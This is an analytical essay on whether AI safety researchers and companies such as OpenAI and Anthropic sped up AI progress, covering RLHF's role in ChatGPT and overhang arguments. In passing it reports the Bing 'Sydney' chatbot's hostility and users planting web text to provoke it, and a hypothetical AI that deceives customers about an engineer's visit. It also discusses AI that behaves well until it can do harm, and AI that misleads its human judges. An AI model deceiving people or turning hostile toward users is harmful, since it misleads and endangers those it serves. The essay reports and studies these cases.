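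Anthropic may also have affected the date by adding to the race, even though it kept Claude private. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI, and that its leaders decided to launch ChatGPT quickly. OpenAI had GPT-4 ready for release within four months anyway, so the rumours probably brought its first popular chatbot forward by a few months at most.

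### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. They had lost confidence in Altman and disagreed with him about safety. Hao says the split was also about power, since Amodei wanted to control AI development himself. One person who left with him told Hao that they were "on a clock", because each new frontier model would cost more and they soon wouldn't be able to afford to compete.

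Tallinn led Anthropic's first round of investment, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, took part. Tallinn accepts that people can fairly criticise him for investing in AI while worrying about it. But he says that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that Anthropic would otherwise have gone to ordinary venture capitalists. He is probably right about 2021, because investors had by then seen GPT-3, which Anthropic's founders had built.

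Anthropic's founders said at first that they would stay near the frontier without leading the race. In a 2022 interview, the Amodeis said the company needed models close to the best to study their dangers, but shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than other companies or stir up excitement about them. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

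*What just happened?* questions how separate the safety work ever was from AI development. Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo points out that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was building one in order to have something to align. He can't tell which of the paper's writers believed the safety argument and which were rationalising.

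A month after the 2023 statement, TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That year Anthropic also let Claude read about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT could. In October 2024 it became the first leading developer to release a model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI released a similar system three months later. Anthropic now has the top-ranked public model.

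Ngo says that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over this change of strategy. He also says that Amodei never publicly discussed an intention not to push the frontier, which made the change hard to challenge. The 2022 interview and the 2023 statement come close to this, but neither is a clear promise, and both left room for Anthropic to catch up.

What would have happened without Anthropic depends on where its founders would have gone. If they had stayed at OpenAI, OpenAI would have had more good researchers and one fewer rival. Another company might also have taken Anthropic's place. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic had released a model as good as OpenAI's best in March 2024, so by this rough comparison a replacement would have caught up with OpenAI about 16 months later than Anthropic did.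 But xAI could learn from Anthropic's products, which a replacement could not have done. Musk also gives AI risk as a reason for his work, so it isn't clear that xAI shows what a company without safety-motivated founders would have done.

### A history without the safety movement

David Manheim, who works on AI policy, has imagined a history in which Yudkowsky never influenced the people who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. In that history, the three companies don't exist, and Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies do most of the research.

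In this history, researchers still invent the transformer, because it is good for translation and easy to run on many chips. In 2021, cloud companies start to sell language models that are only a little better than GPT-2 as office software. Nobody trains a much larger one until hobbyists find that more data helps and the big companies copy them. Models as large as the one behind ChatGPT arrive in 2025, and models the size of GPT-4 in 2026, each about three years later than in our world. Companies then find that scaling is profitable and spend billions on it, using the better chips of 2027. By 2028, AI has almost caught up with the very fast progress that *AI 2027* forecasts for our world.

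The delay therefore shrinks from three years to about one. Manheim doesn't claim the story is evidence, and it depends on some convenient events. In particular, ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to others during the pandemic, so chips are plentiful when companies want them. Without this invented licensing, progress in 2027 would be slower. Whether slow early progress leads to faster progress later is a separate dispute.

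The more useful part of Manheim's history is that it removes people's current worry about AI as well as the safety movement's effect on investment. Estimates of how much the movement sped AI up usually remove only the effect on investment. In the story, a telephone company's AI system closes complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited, and the company adds a monitoring screen and carries on. Nobody calls this misalignment, because nobody thinks of the software as having goals.

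One reader thought even three years overstated the delay. The reader guessed that without Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, AI would have been only six months to a year behind by 2025. The reader argued that thinking machines were already familiar from philosophy classes, films and chess computers, and that Yudkowsky's introductions mostly sped up deals that other people would have made. Manheim replied that this treats technology as if it developed on a fixed schedule. He said that solar power was largely neglected for a couple of decades when nobody was excited about it, and that companies like Microsoft and Facebook might not have chosen to focus on language models.

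### How large was the effect?

Few people have put a number on the total. The available guesses remove different things from history:

| What the guess removes | Estimated effect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole AI safety community | At most 24 to 48 months | Other organisations were already scaling up from 2012 |
| Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | 6 to 12 months by 2025 | Ideas about thinking machines were already widespread |
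| OpenAI | At least a few years, for a product like ChatGPT | No other company would have paid for the same scaling |
| Anthropic | 3 to 5 months, as of 2023 | Competition made OpenAI release its models earlier |

The first guess comes from a commenter under *What just happened?*, who argued that the effect was smaller than Ngo's history implies. The commenter thought AI mainly needed more computing power, which other organisations were already adding, so the safety community couldn't have sped up AI by five years, let alone decades. The commenter doesn't say which milestone would otherwise have come later.

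A rough calculation gives a similar range for a model like GPT-3. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. Better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months, by Carlsmith's figure. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given model roughly every 6.3 months. If the next company had been willing to spend only a tenth of what OpenAI spent, it would have waited 21 months for the price to fall far enough, or 42 months if it had been willing to spend only a hundredth.

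Both inputs could be wrong for a world without OpenAI. With less money and fewer people working on large models, methods would probably have improved more slowly, lengthening the wait, but other companies' budgets were rising, which would have shortened it. The calculation also covers only one model, and later models might have been delayed less.

The guess about Anthropic comes from an online exchange in 2023. A commenter thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out early because of Anthropic, and that each month by which a product was released early would bring transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) forward by at least a month. An early product brings in money and talent, and the resulting AI helps build the next one.

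The person they were arguing with called this a big leap. Well-funded companies were already working about as fast as they could between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so an earlier ChatGPT didn't help them much. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 on the same date either way, GPT-4 might have attracted most of the same investment a few months later. An early release also gets governments' attention sooner, and they may slow development. These are good reasons to doubt that releasing one product three months earlier brings everything after it forward by three months. But the effect may still not have been close to zero, because investors who put in money a few months earlier may also have ordered chips and data centres earlier.

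Adding up the rows of the table would count some months more than once, because the safety community contributed to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies' histories are linked. Anthropic could hardly have recruited a team that had built GPT-3 if OpenAI hadn't existed.

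## Did research on human feedback bring ChatGPT forward?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that alignment researchers had developed for safety reasons. The charge that their work sped AI up combines three claims:

1. RLHF made the product better.
2. Without RLHF, no such product would have succeeded for some time.
3. The earlier product sped up the rest of the field.

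The claim that human feedback improved ChatGPT and the claim that it brought ChatGPT forward need separate evidence. Even a large improvement in quality doesn't change any dates if a worse chatbot would have been just as popular.

### How the training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers.

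First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. This is ordinary *supervised* training, in which a model copies examples.

Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

Third, the researchers trained a separate *reward model* to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first answer. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2.

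Fourth, the language model answered about 31,000 requests, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase

*score − β × log(P_new / P_old)*

where *P_new* is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and *P_old* is the probability that it would have done so after the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is there because the reward model is only a rough copy of people's tastes. Without the penalty, the language model can learn strange answers that score well but that people dislike. The number β sets how strong the penalty is. At the best balance between the two terms, an answer that scores β higher than another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7.

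### Why safety researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they judge to be good. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and because an AI might behave well until it could do serious harm. He hoped to fix these problems with more elaborate methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that the basic version worked.

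He still thinks this was worthwhile. The more elaborate methods use the same parts as RLHF, and researchers learned how to turn alignment ideas into working systems. RLHF also makes it easier to produce realistic examples of AI misleading the people who judge it.

Christiano concedes that he expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results too early, on a mid-sized OpenAI model, when they needed models about a hundred times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and worked in the meantime on methods better suited to small models. Ngo is harsher in *What just happened?*, saying that, "to a first approximation", the next step after RLHF never came. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied there that researchers still had to study RLHF first to tell whether debate added anything to it.

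When a commenter argued that RLHF research made no difference if others would have done it anyway, Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He said the same of scaling up language models, so he holds benefits and harms to the same standard.

### Did RLHF make a better product?

To test InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took requests from customers whose data they hadn't used in training and asked contractors which model's answer they preferred. The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 extra text to get it to follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with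 41% of GPT-3's.

Ngo uses the first of these results against Christiano, who had claimed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. Ngo quotes OpenAI's summary in *What just happened?* and adds in brackets that the larger, losing model was "trained with supervised fine-tuning". If so, RLHF would have beaten imitation with a model a hundredth the size, and Christiano's claim would be seriously weakened.

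But the losing model was plain GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. The chart Ngo cites shows how often each model's answers beat those of a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, which the paper uses as a baseline. He seems to have confused this baseline with GPT-3.

This matters because plain GPT-3 was easy to beat. When the researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. Even a small model will look better if it responds with a story.

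The paper also reports a comparison that fits Christiano's claim better. InstructGPT's answers beat those of the supervised baseline 73% of the time, which is a real advantage but much less dramatic than a hundredfold difference in model size. Even that figure may overstate the advantage over the kind of training Christiano had in mind, because InstructGPT had the contractors' rankings as well as their demonstrations, and a company without RLHF could have paid for more demonstrations instead.

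Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, raised a different objection, which Ngo reports in a footnote. She thought the result was probably overfitted to contractors' tastes, because InstructGPT was trained to produce answers that contractors preferred and was then judged by contractors. Ouyang and colleagues had partly tested for this. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the original contractors and used them to predict the choices of the rest. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose choices were used in training.

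InstructGPT therefore hadn't just learned the quirks of 40 people. But the second group came from the same hiring companies, and paid judges may share tastes that customers don't. For example, InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions, and the researchers suspected this was because they had told the contractors to reward humility. In the comments under his post, Ngo conceded that overfitting could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still found it suspicious that Christiano, one of the paper's authors, hadn't discussed its results when judging how much RLHF mattered.

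Christiano relied on a different comparison, between two models that OpenAI sold to software developers. A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explained that text-davinci-002 was trained by imitation, while text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, was trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

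This comparison is also imperfect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, so it had also learned from human feedback. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models. The comparison mostly shows how much reinforcement learning adds once a company is already collecting human ratings, and it provides little evidence about what would have happened if nobody had thought of collecting them.

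Hassabis's remark about Sparrow, that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", has the same weakness as the InstructGPT headline. He was comparing Sparrow with "raw networks", which had no training in conversation. His remark supports the claim that RLHF made chatbots better, but doesn't show that imitation would have failed.

### Would ChatGPT have had to wait?

Christiano thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly for reasons other than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users instead of serving software developers, and had made it easy to try. Language models had also improved greatly since GPT-3 without the public noticing. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time, and that imitation worked nearly as well.

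Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, was baffled by this. In the comments, he called RLHF "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that it accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that the underlying model had become significantly more capable between the two. Another commenter thought that a journalist or investor would have been about as excited by a chatbot built with imitation and clever prompts. But a commenter who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation had found the results unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was plainly better on the day it came out.

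Habryka's better argument is that companies need to stop a chatbot from saying outrageous things, and that this would have been much harder if it had been trained only to imitate examples. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might make only a modest difference to good answers but a bigger one to bad answers, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on the bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right about average quality and Habryka right about whether OpenAI would have had a usable product. Meta withdrew its Galactica demo after three days, which shows how much a few bad answers can matter.

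But InstructGPT gives this argument only limited support. Ouyang and colleagues found that it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when they asked both models to be respectful. Without that request there was no difference, and when they asked for toxic answers, InstructGPT's were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had taught it to follow instructions, and OpenAI had to do further work to make its models refuse such requests.

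#### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft's release of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 looked like a natural experiment. Users soon found that the chatbot could be hostile and sometimes called itself Sydney. In *AI #1*, the blogger thezvi quotes a reply to a user who had published its instructions, in which the chatbot said those rules were more important than not harming him.

In a comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the chatbot misbehaved because it was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly trained on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Branwen later marked this guess as confirmed. The programmer Simon Willison, who had similar suspicions, summarised the theory in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*. In his summary, Microsoft rushed to release AI search before Google did,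 using a model that OpenAI had licensed to it before adding RLHF.

Habryka took Bing as a test of what a company would have had without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". Ngo also cited Bing as evidence that RLHF made ChatGPT pleasant to use.

If Branwen is right, Bing does show that a strong model trained on dialogues can behave much worse than ChatGPT. But it differed from ChatGPT in several other ways:

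- Microsoft may have trained it badly. A commenter noted that it repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA did not, although neither had gone through reinforcement learning.
- It could read web pages during a conversation, so users could plant text online to provoke it.
- It ran on a larger model. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* raised the possibility that such behaviour is harder to remove from larger models.

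Microsoft also kept the chatbot running after the failure, though it limited the length of conversations. This counts against the second claim, because a large company released a chatbot without RLHF and didn't withdraw it despite very bad publicity. But ChatGPT had already succeeded, and Microsoft might have been less patient with Sydney if nobody had yet shown that people wanted such a product.

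Character.AI's chatbots are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They impressed many people and seemed to depend mostly on prompts and training on role-play dialogues. But the company may have used some RLHF too, and people tolerate more mistakes from an invented character than from an assistant they rely on for facts.

#### How long would it have taken?

If OpenAI had needed RLHF and its alignment team hadn't developed it, somebody else might have. Computing power was no obstacle, since by Ouyang and colleagues' figures, training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed. They concluded that improving existing models this way was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones, at least for the work OpenAI's customers wanted. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLHF hardly mattered commercially.

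Habryka pointed out that, even so, no company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Sparrow is weak evidence for Christiano's view, because Irving had also come from OpenAI. Hassabis has said he thought that "just using RL seemed too easy" to work, so he probably wouldn't have started the project himself. This suggests that a replacement at DeepMind would have been slow to appear.

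Christiano was confident that someone would have done RLHF once it mattered commercially. He expected John Schulman, who led the ChatGPT team and specialised in reinforcement learning, to have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was also safety-motivated, and might have held back if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

Without research on human feedback, a delay of a few months seems more likely than no delay or one of several years. OpenAI already had a much stronger model, GPT-4, and could have built a tolerable chatbot by imitation learning while it looked for a better method. Christiano thought the public would probably have noticed how good language models had become when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Without RLHF, that would have happened a little later, because OpenAI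 used RLHF on GPT-4 too.

### How much did an earlier ChatGPT matter?

In January 2023 ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a note by the bank UBS that Habryka posted in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. UBS's analysts couldn't recall a consumer app that had grown faster. Habryka had compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. After seeing the user estimate, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

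Christiano at first objected that the $10 billion figure was much too high. He argued that if ChatGPT, GPT-3, the transformer, better chips and the decisions of Google's leaders all got credit on that scale, the total would far exceed the amount by which AI investment could have varied. He later noticed that this wasn't quite right, because the effects of independent causes combine by their squares. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each produce a typical variation of $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

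They also found that they had been using different totals. Habryka guessed that worldwide investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably willing to accept this estimate, but he thought even a lasting increase of this size would bring AGI forward by only one or two weeks, and an increase in a single year by less than a week. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, including its other effects.

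Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought money attracted by ChatGPT was three to five times as likely to speed up AGI as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it would go directly to building AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of each, well under a year by either estimate. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks by his numbers. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained by imitation would have done about as well, so his figure for RLHF would be a small part of one to four weeks.

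Christiano also made a "wild guess" that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is just over four days. But this is one person's marginal effect, and the combined effect of everyone who worked on RLHF could be much larger.

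The main disagreement is about how much a delay to ChatGPT would have delayed AGI. Suppose that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the public when it came out 15 weeks later. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks then implies that between 7% and 27% of the delay would have carried over to AGI. Habryka's range implies that at least half would have, and slightly more than all of it at the top end. AGI could have been delayed by longer than ChatGPT if ChatGPT made the race permanently more intense or if its replacement would have come later than GPT-4.

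Christiano and Habryka made their guesses within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. The boom since then has been larger than most people expected, and Ngo now calls the release one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. But we can't infer from the size of the boom what would have happened if it had started a few months later. Investors might have spent nearly as much by 2026, or their spending might still be a few months behind.

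### What later training methods change

Developers can now train models on human preferences without the whole RLHF procedure. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several alternatives. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by how much training has raised its probability, a rule derived from the balance in RLHF's fourth step. Kahneman-Tversky optimization needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable.

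These methods suggest that human judgements mattered more than the way OpenAI used them. If RLHF had failed or nobody had tried it, companies might have found another way to use the same judgements. But the simpler methods appeared after ChatGPT, and researchers derived direct preference optimization from RLHF's formula, so these methods might have come later without RLHF.

AI can now do much of the judging of model outputs too. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how Anthropic replaced human feedback with AI feedback in some of its training. A company starting today could therefore collect preferences with far fewer people. That makes RLHF easier to replace than it was in 2022, when a developer needed a team of contractors and had less published work to copy.

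RLHF may have affected the pace of AI most through reasoning models, which the estimates from early 2023 didn't include. Christiano argued that RLHF didn't seem to increase the abilities that make AI dangerous, except indirectly, by making AI more useful. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to make language models much better at mathematics and programming, by rewarding them for correct answers. Practice with RLHF may have helped developers do this sooner.

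How much it helped isn't clear. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so this training doesn't need human feedback. The reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT also came from ordinary capabilities work. Schulman and his colleagues published it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. A company that had never tried RLHF could have combined the same parts, though it would have had less practice at running reinforcement learning on large language models. That practice might have saved the leading developers between a few weeks and a year.

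## Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

People who helped ChatGPT arrive sooner can accept that they moved AGI closer and still argue that slower progress later will make up for some of the lost time. Their argument depends on *overhangs*, which are unused room for fast progress, such as chips nobody is using for AI yet or known methods nobody has tried on a large model. If developers use up that room today, they will have less of it when AI becomes dangerous, so progress should be slower when extra time is most useful.

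Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson touched on overhangs of hardware in a 2008 debate, according to *What just happened?*. Later versions of the argument cover at least four kinds:

- *Hardware.* The world has far more chips than AI developers use, so a developer could grow quickly by buying or renting them.
- *Methods.* Researchers have found improvements, or could easily find them, that nobody has put into a frontier model.
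- *Investment.* Developers spend little compared with what investors would pay if they saw what AI could do.
- *Public understanding.* AI is better than most people think, so companies and governments will react suddenly once they notice.

One kind can release another, as when ChatGPT showed the public how good language models had become and the money followed.

### What the argument claims

Ngo objects that things take time, so doing them earlier lets people do more later. That is a good reason to think faster progress now makes every later milestone arrive sooner. But the overhang argument is about how long AI stays near a given level of ability, and that period can get longer even if it starts and ends sooner.

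Let A be the level at which AI starts to be dangerous, and B some much higher level. If an action brings A forward by one day and B forward by 1 − *c* days, the time between A and B grows by *c* days. So *c* is the fraction of the day lost before A that is regained between A and B.

If *c* is 0.5, AI reaches B half a day sooner but takes half a day longer to get there from A. If *c* is 0, AI reaches B a full day sooner, and the time from A to B doesn't change. If *c* is negative, B moves forward by more than A did, so the time between them shrinks. AI reaches B later than it otherwise would have only if *c* is above 1, and people who use the argument don't usually claim that much.

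The value of *c* can't be positive for every input. If chips, methods, money and public awareness all arrived a day earlier, everything after them would also happen a day earlier, with no later slowdown to offset the gain. An overhang is an imbalance in which one input has fallen behind the others and can catch up quickly, so speeding up that input reduces the imbalance, while speeding up one that is already ahead increases it.

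### An early start and a late start

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how this works. One point of ability is either a doubling of the chips in use or an improvement in methods that helps as much. The world's supply of chips doubles every year whatever AI developers do, and methods improve by one point a year once research starts. Level A is 10 points and level B is 14.

An early developer starts in year 0 and always uses all the chips available. It gains two points a year, one from chips and one from methods.

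A late developer starts in year 6 with as few chips as the early one had, although the supply is now 64 times as large. It can double its chips three times a year until it uses up the surplus in year 9. Until then, it gains four points a year.

| | Start in year 0 | Start in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches level A | year 5 | year 8.5 |
| Reaches level B | year 7 | year 10 |
| Time between A and B | 24 months | 18 months |

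The early start brings A forward by three and a half years and B by three. Half a year of the speedup is lost between A and B, so *c* is about 0.14. Someone who only wants B to come later should prefer the late start, while someone who only wants more time between A and B should prefer the early one.

The overhang has an effect here only because some of it is left when AI reaches A. A developer that started in year 4 would use up the surplus by year 6, at 8 points. It would reach A in year 7 and B in year 9, the same 24-month gap as for the early developer. A two-year delay would therefore not shorten the time near the dangerous level.

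### Christiano's and Altman's versions

In his January 2023 defence of RLHF research, Christiano argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they realised, and he expected the abrupt catch-up to cancel most of the benefit of the delay. He also said he would much rather the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A developer already spending $10 billion has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

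Later that year he applied the argument to *language-model agents*, language models wrapped in software that lets them carry out longer tasks in steps. Companies were spending billions on larger models, and he argued that if they spent only millions on agents, a small increase in that spending could later produce a large jump. He guessed that bringing AI forward by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

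Christiano thought half a day would be worth about as much to technical safety researchers once AI was very powerful as a full day now, because they could study the dangerous systems directly. He was therefore ambivalent about speeding up agents, and strongly discouraged people from doing it as a way to improve safety.

His argument about agents depended on what would make them better. One critic replied at the time that developers would gain more from training models directly on complicated tasks than from wrapping software around them. The critic seems to have been closer to the truth. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The rise sped up in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length.

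Progress sped up in this way on three of the four measures that Epoch AI checked. The exception was a test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a format that recent training hasn't focused on. If most of the later gains came from a new kind of training, work on agent software in 2023 can't have used up many of them, and the estimate of half a day was probably too high.

Altman made the hardware version of the argument in February 2023, in a post about OpenAI's plans for AGI. He wrote that many people at the company thought AGI would be safest if it came soon and then improved slowly. He argued that an early start made slow improvement more likely because it left less of a "compute overhang". This holds only if starting early doesn't speed up the growth of chip supply, as in the model above. His reported plans for chip factories conflict with that assumption because they would increase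 the supply.

### When success pays for more chips

AI's early success has attracted investment in hardware. *What just happened?* cites estimates that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on equipment and buildings than the world invests in oil and natural gas production.

This can reverse the model's result. Suppose that for either developer, a popular product at 4 points starts an investment boom, and three years later, when new factories open, the chip supply begins to double twice a year. The early developer has its product in year 2, so the extra chips arrive in year 5, just as it reaches A, and it gets from A to B in 16 months instead of 24. The late developer has its product in year 7 and reaches B in year 10, before the extra chips can help, so getting from A to B still takes it 18 months.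 The early start now leaves less time between A and B than the late start does.

In 2023, Christiano wrote that he expected the boom to run into limits. Developers would get an immediate boost if they bought every available chip. The next boost would have to wait until TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, could produce more, and the one after that would need new factories. He has been partly right so far. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

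But sales are still doubling every nine months, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. If spending had stayed constant, sales would have taken ten years to grow as much as they now grow in three. So a three-year boom leaves developers with fewer chips at level A only if it brings A forward by more than seven years, and the highest guess for the effect of the whole safety community was four years.

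Constant spending is an extreme assumption, because somebody would probably have started a boom eventually. If ChatGPT only moved the boom and AI progress forward by six months, developers will reach A with about as many chips as they would have had anyway. In that case *c* is close to 0, but this is still a weak defence of releasing ChatGPT early.

The growth in chips therefore weakens the hardware version of the argument when people use it to defend popular products, fundraising or chip factories. It does less to weaken the case for work that improves methods without attracting much money. The fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth somewhat supports the investment version, since it suggests that developers could make the cheapest increases only once.

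### Defending every input in turn

Ngo's sharper complaint in *What just happened?* is that people justify speeding up one input to AI progress by assuming that another will be the limit later. Someone who wants to speed up algorithms assumes the limit will be chips, while someone who wants more investment assumes it will be something else. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed limiting factor is always whatever nobody in AI safety has decided to work on yet. He has talked to several people in AI governance who are considering starting a Europe-wide AI project. He also points to Situational Awareness, an investment fund whose founder used to work on alignment at OpenAI, which put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production.

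Christiano had anticipated part of this complaint. He pointed out that *c* has to average zero across all inputs. He thought it was above zero for software and for investment in machine learning, and well below zero for better and more plentiful chips. By his account, people who sped up chip production were making the later period shorter.

That answers the complaint against Christiano, but not against the field as a whole. If different people use overhang arguments to defend speeding up algorithms, investment, public awareness and chips, they can't all be right, and together they may have sped up AI development without any later slowdown to offset it. Any one of them could still be right about their own input, if they can say which other input will be scarce later and why nobody will relieve the shortage.

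Efforts to slow AI down raise the same question. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that almost every method of slowing AI creates an overhang. If developers agree to cap their models' abilities but continue their research, they build up methods they aren't using. If they move chips from capabilities work to something else, they can move them back later.

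Larsen and colleagues still favour slowing down. A developer that breaks the cap may grow very quickly, but they expect it to return to roughly the original trend, not overshoot it. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. Developers may also never rush through the overhang, if the limits last or are lifted gradually. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even when *c* is positive, and people who cite overhangs against every delay need to show that the later rush would do more harm than the delay did good.

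### When AI improves its own software

Hardware was the overhang argument's most plausible source of delay, because chip factories take years to build. But if AI can soon improve its own methods quickly on existing chips, the wait for new factories may not slow it down at all. Ngo notes that Christiano and other safety researchers now take this possibility seriously. If they are right, he argues, all the work that people justified by hardware overhangs has been moving the world towards a very fast change. He doesn't expect such a change, but he argues that people who do can't also rely on a shortage of chips to slow things down.

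One reply is that self-improvement should be slower if it starts on fewer chips, because fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. In the model without a boom, the late developer reaches level A with 5.7 times as many chips in use as the early one. Its research then goes 5.7 times as fast if the speed of AI-run research is proportional to the number of chips, or 2.4 times as fast if speed grows only with the square root of that number.

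Christiano made a similar point by imagining a history in which people trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. AI would then already have been using a much larger share of the world's hardware. He thought a period of rapid self-improvement would plausibly have been several times slower.

The reply depends on its claim about the number of chips. In Christiano's 2012 example, GPT-4 arrives more than a decade early but the hardware of the time is unchanged. The actual boom sped up AI by much less and multiplied the number of chips, so developers may well start self-improvement with more chips than they would have had on a slower path.

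How much chips matter is also uncertain. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) describes self-improvement as a loop in which better AI does more research and more research makes better AI. Progress speeds up if each round adds enough to the next without extra chips. Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and METR guesses that this is mostly because of AI. Growth in computing power for training didn't speed up over the same period.

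Davidson thinks this counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra researchers hardly help unless chips grow faster too. It doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that chips will cap progress at several times today's pace. If he is right about the cap, a developer that starts with fewer chips will reach it sooner, so the hardware version of the argument still partly holds.

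Some methods also don't help much until developers have enough chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Researchers who start early can't use up these gains, because the hardware needed to get them isn't available yet. This weakens the methods version of the argument, since some easy gains will remain however hard people work now. The same dependence would slow down an AI trying to improve itself on a fixed number of chips, though Davidson thinks this effect is probably small.

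### What the fall in pretraining loss suggests

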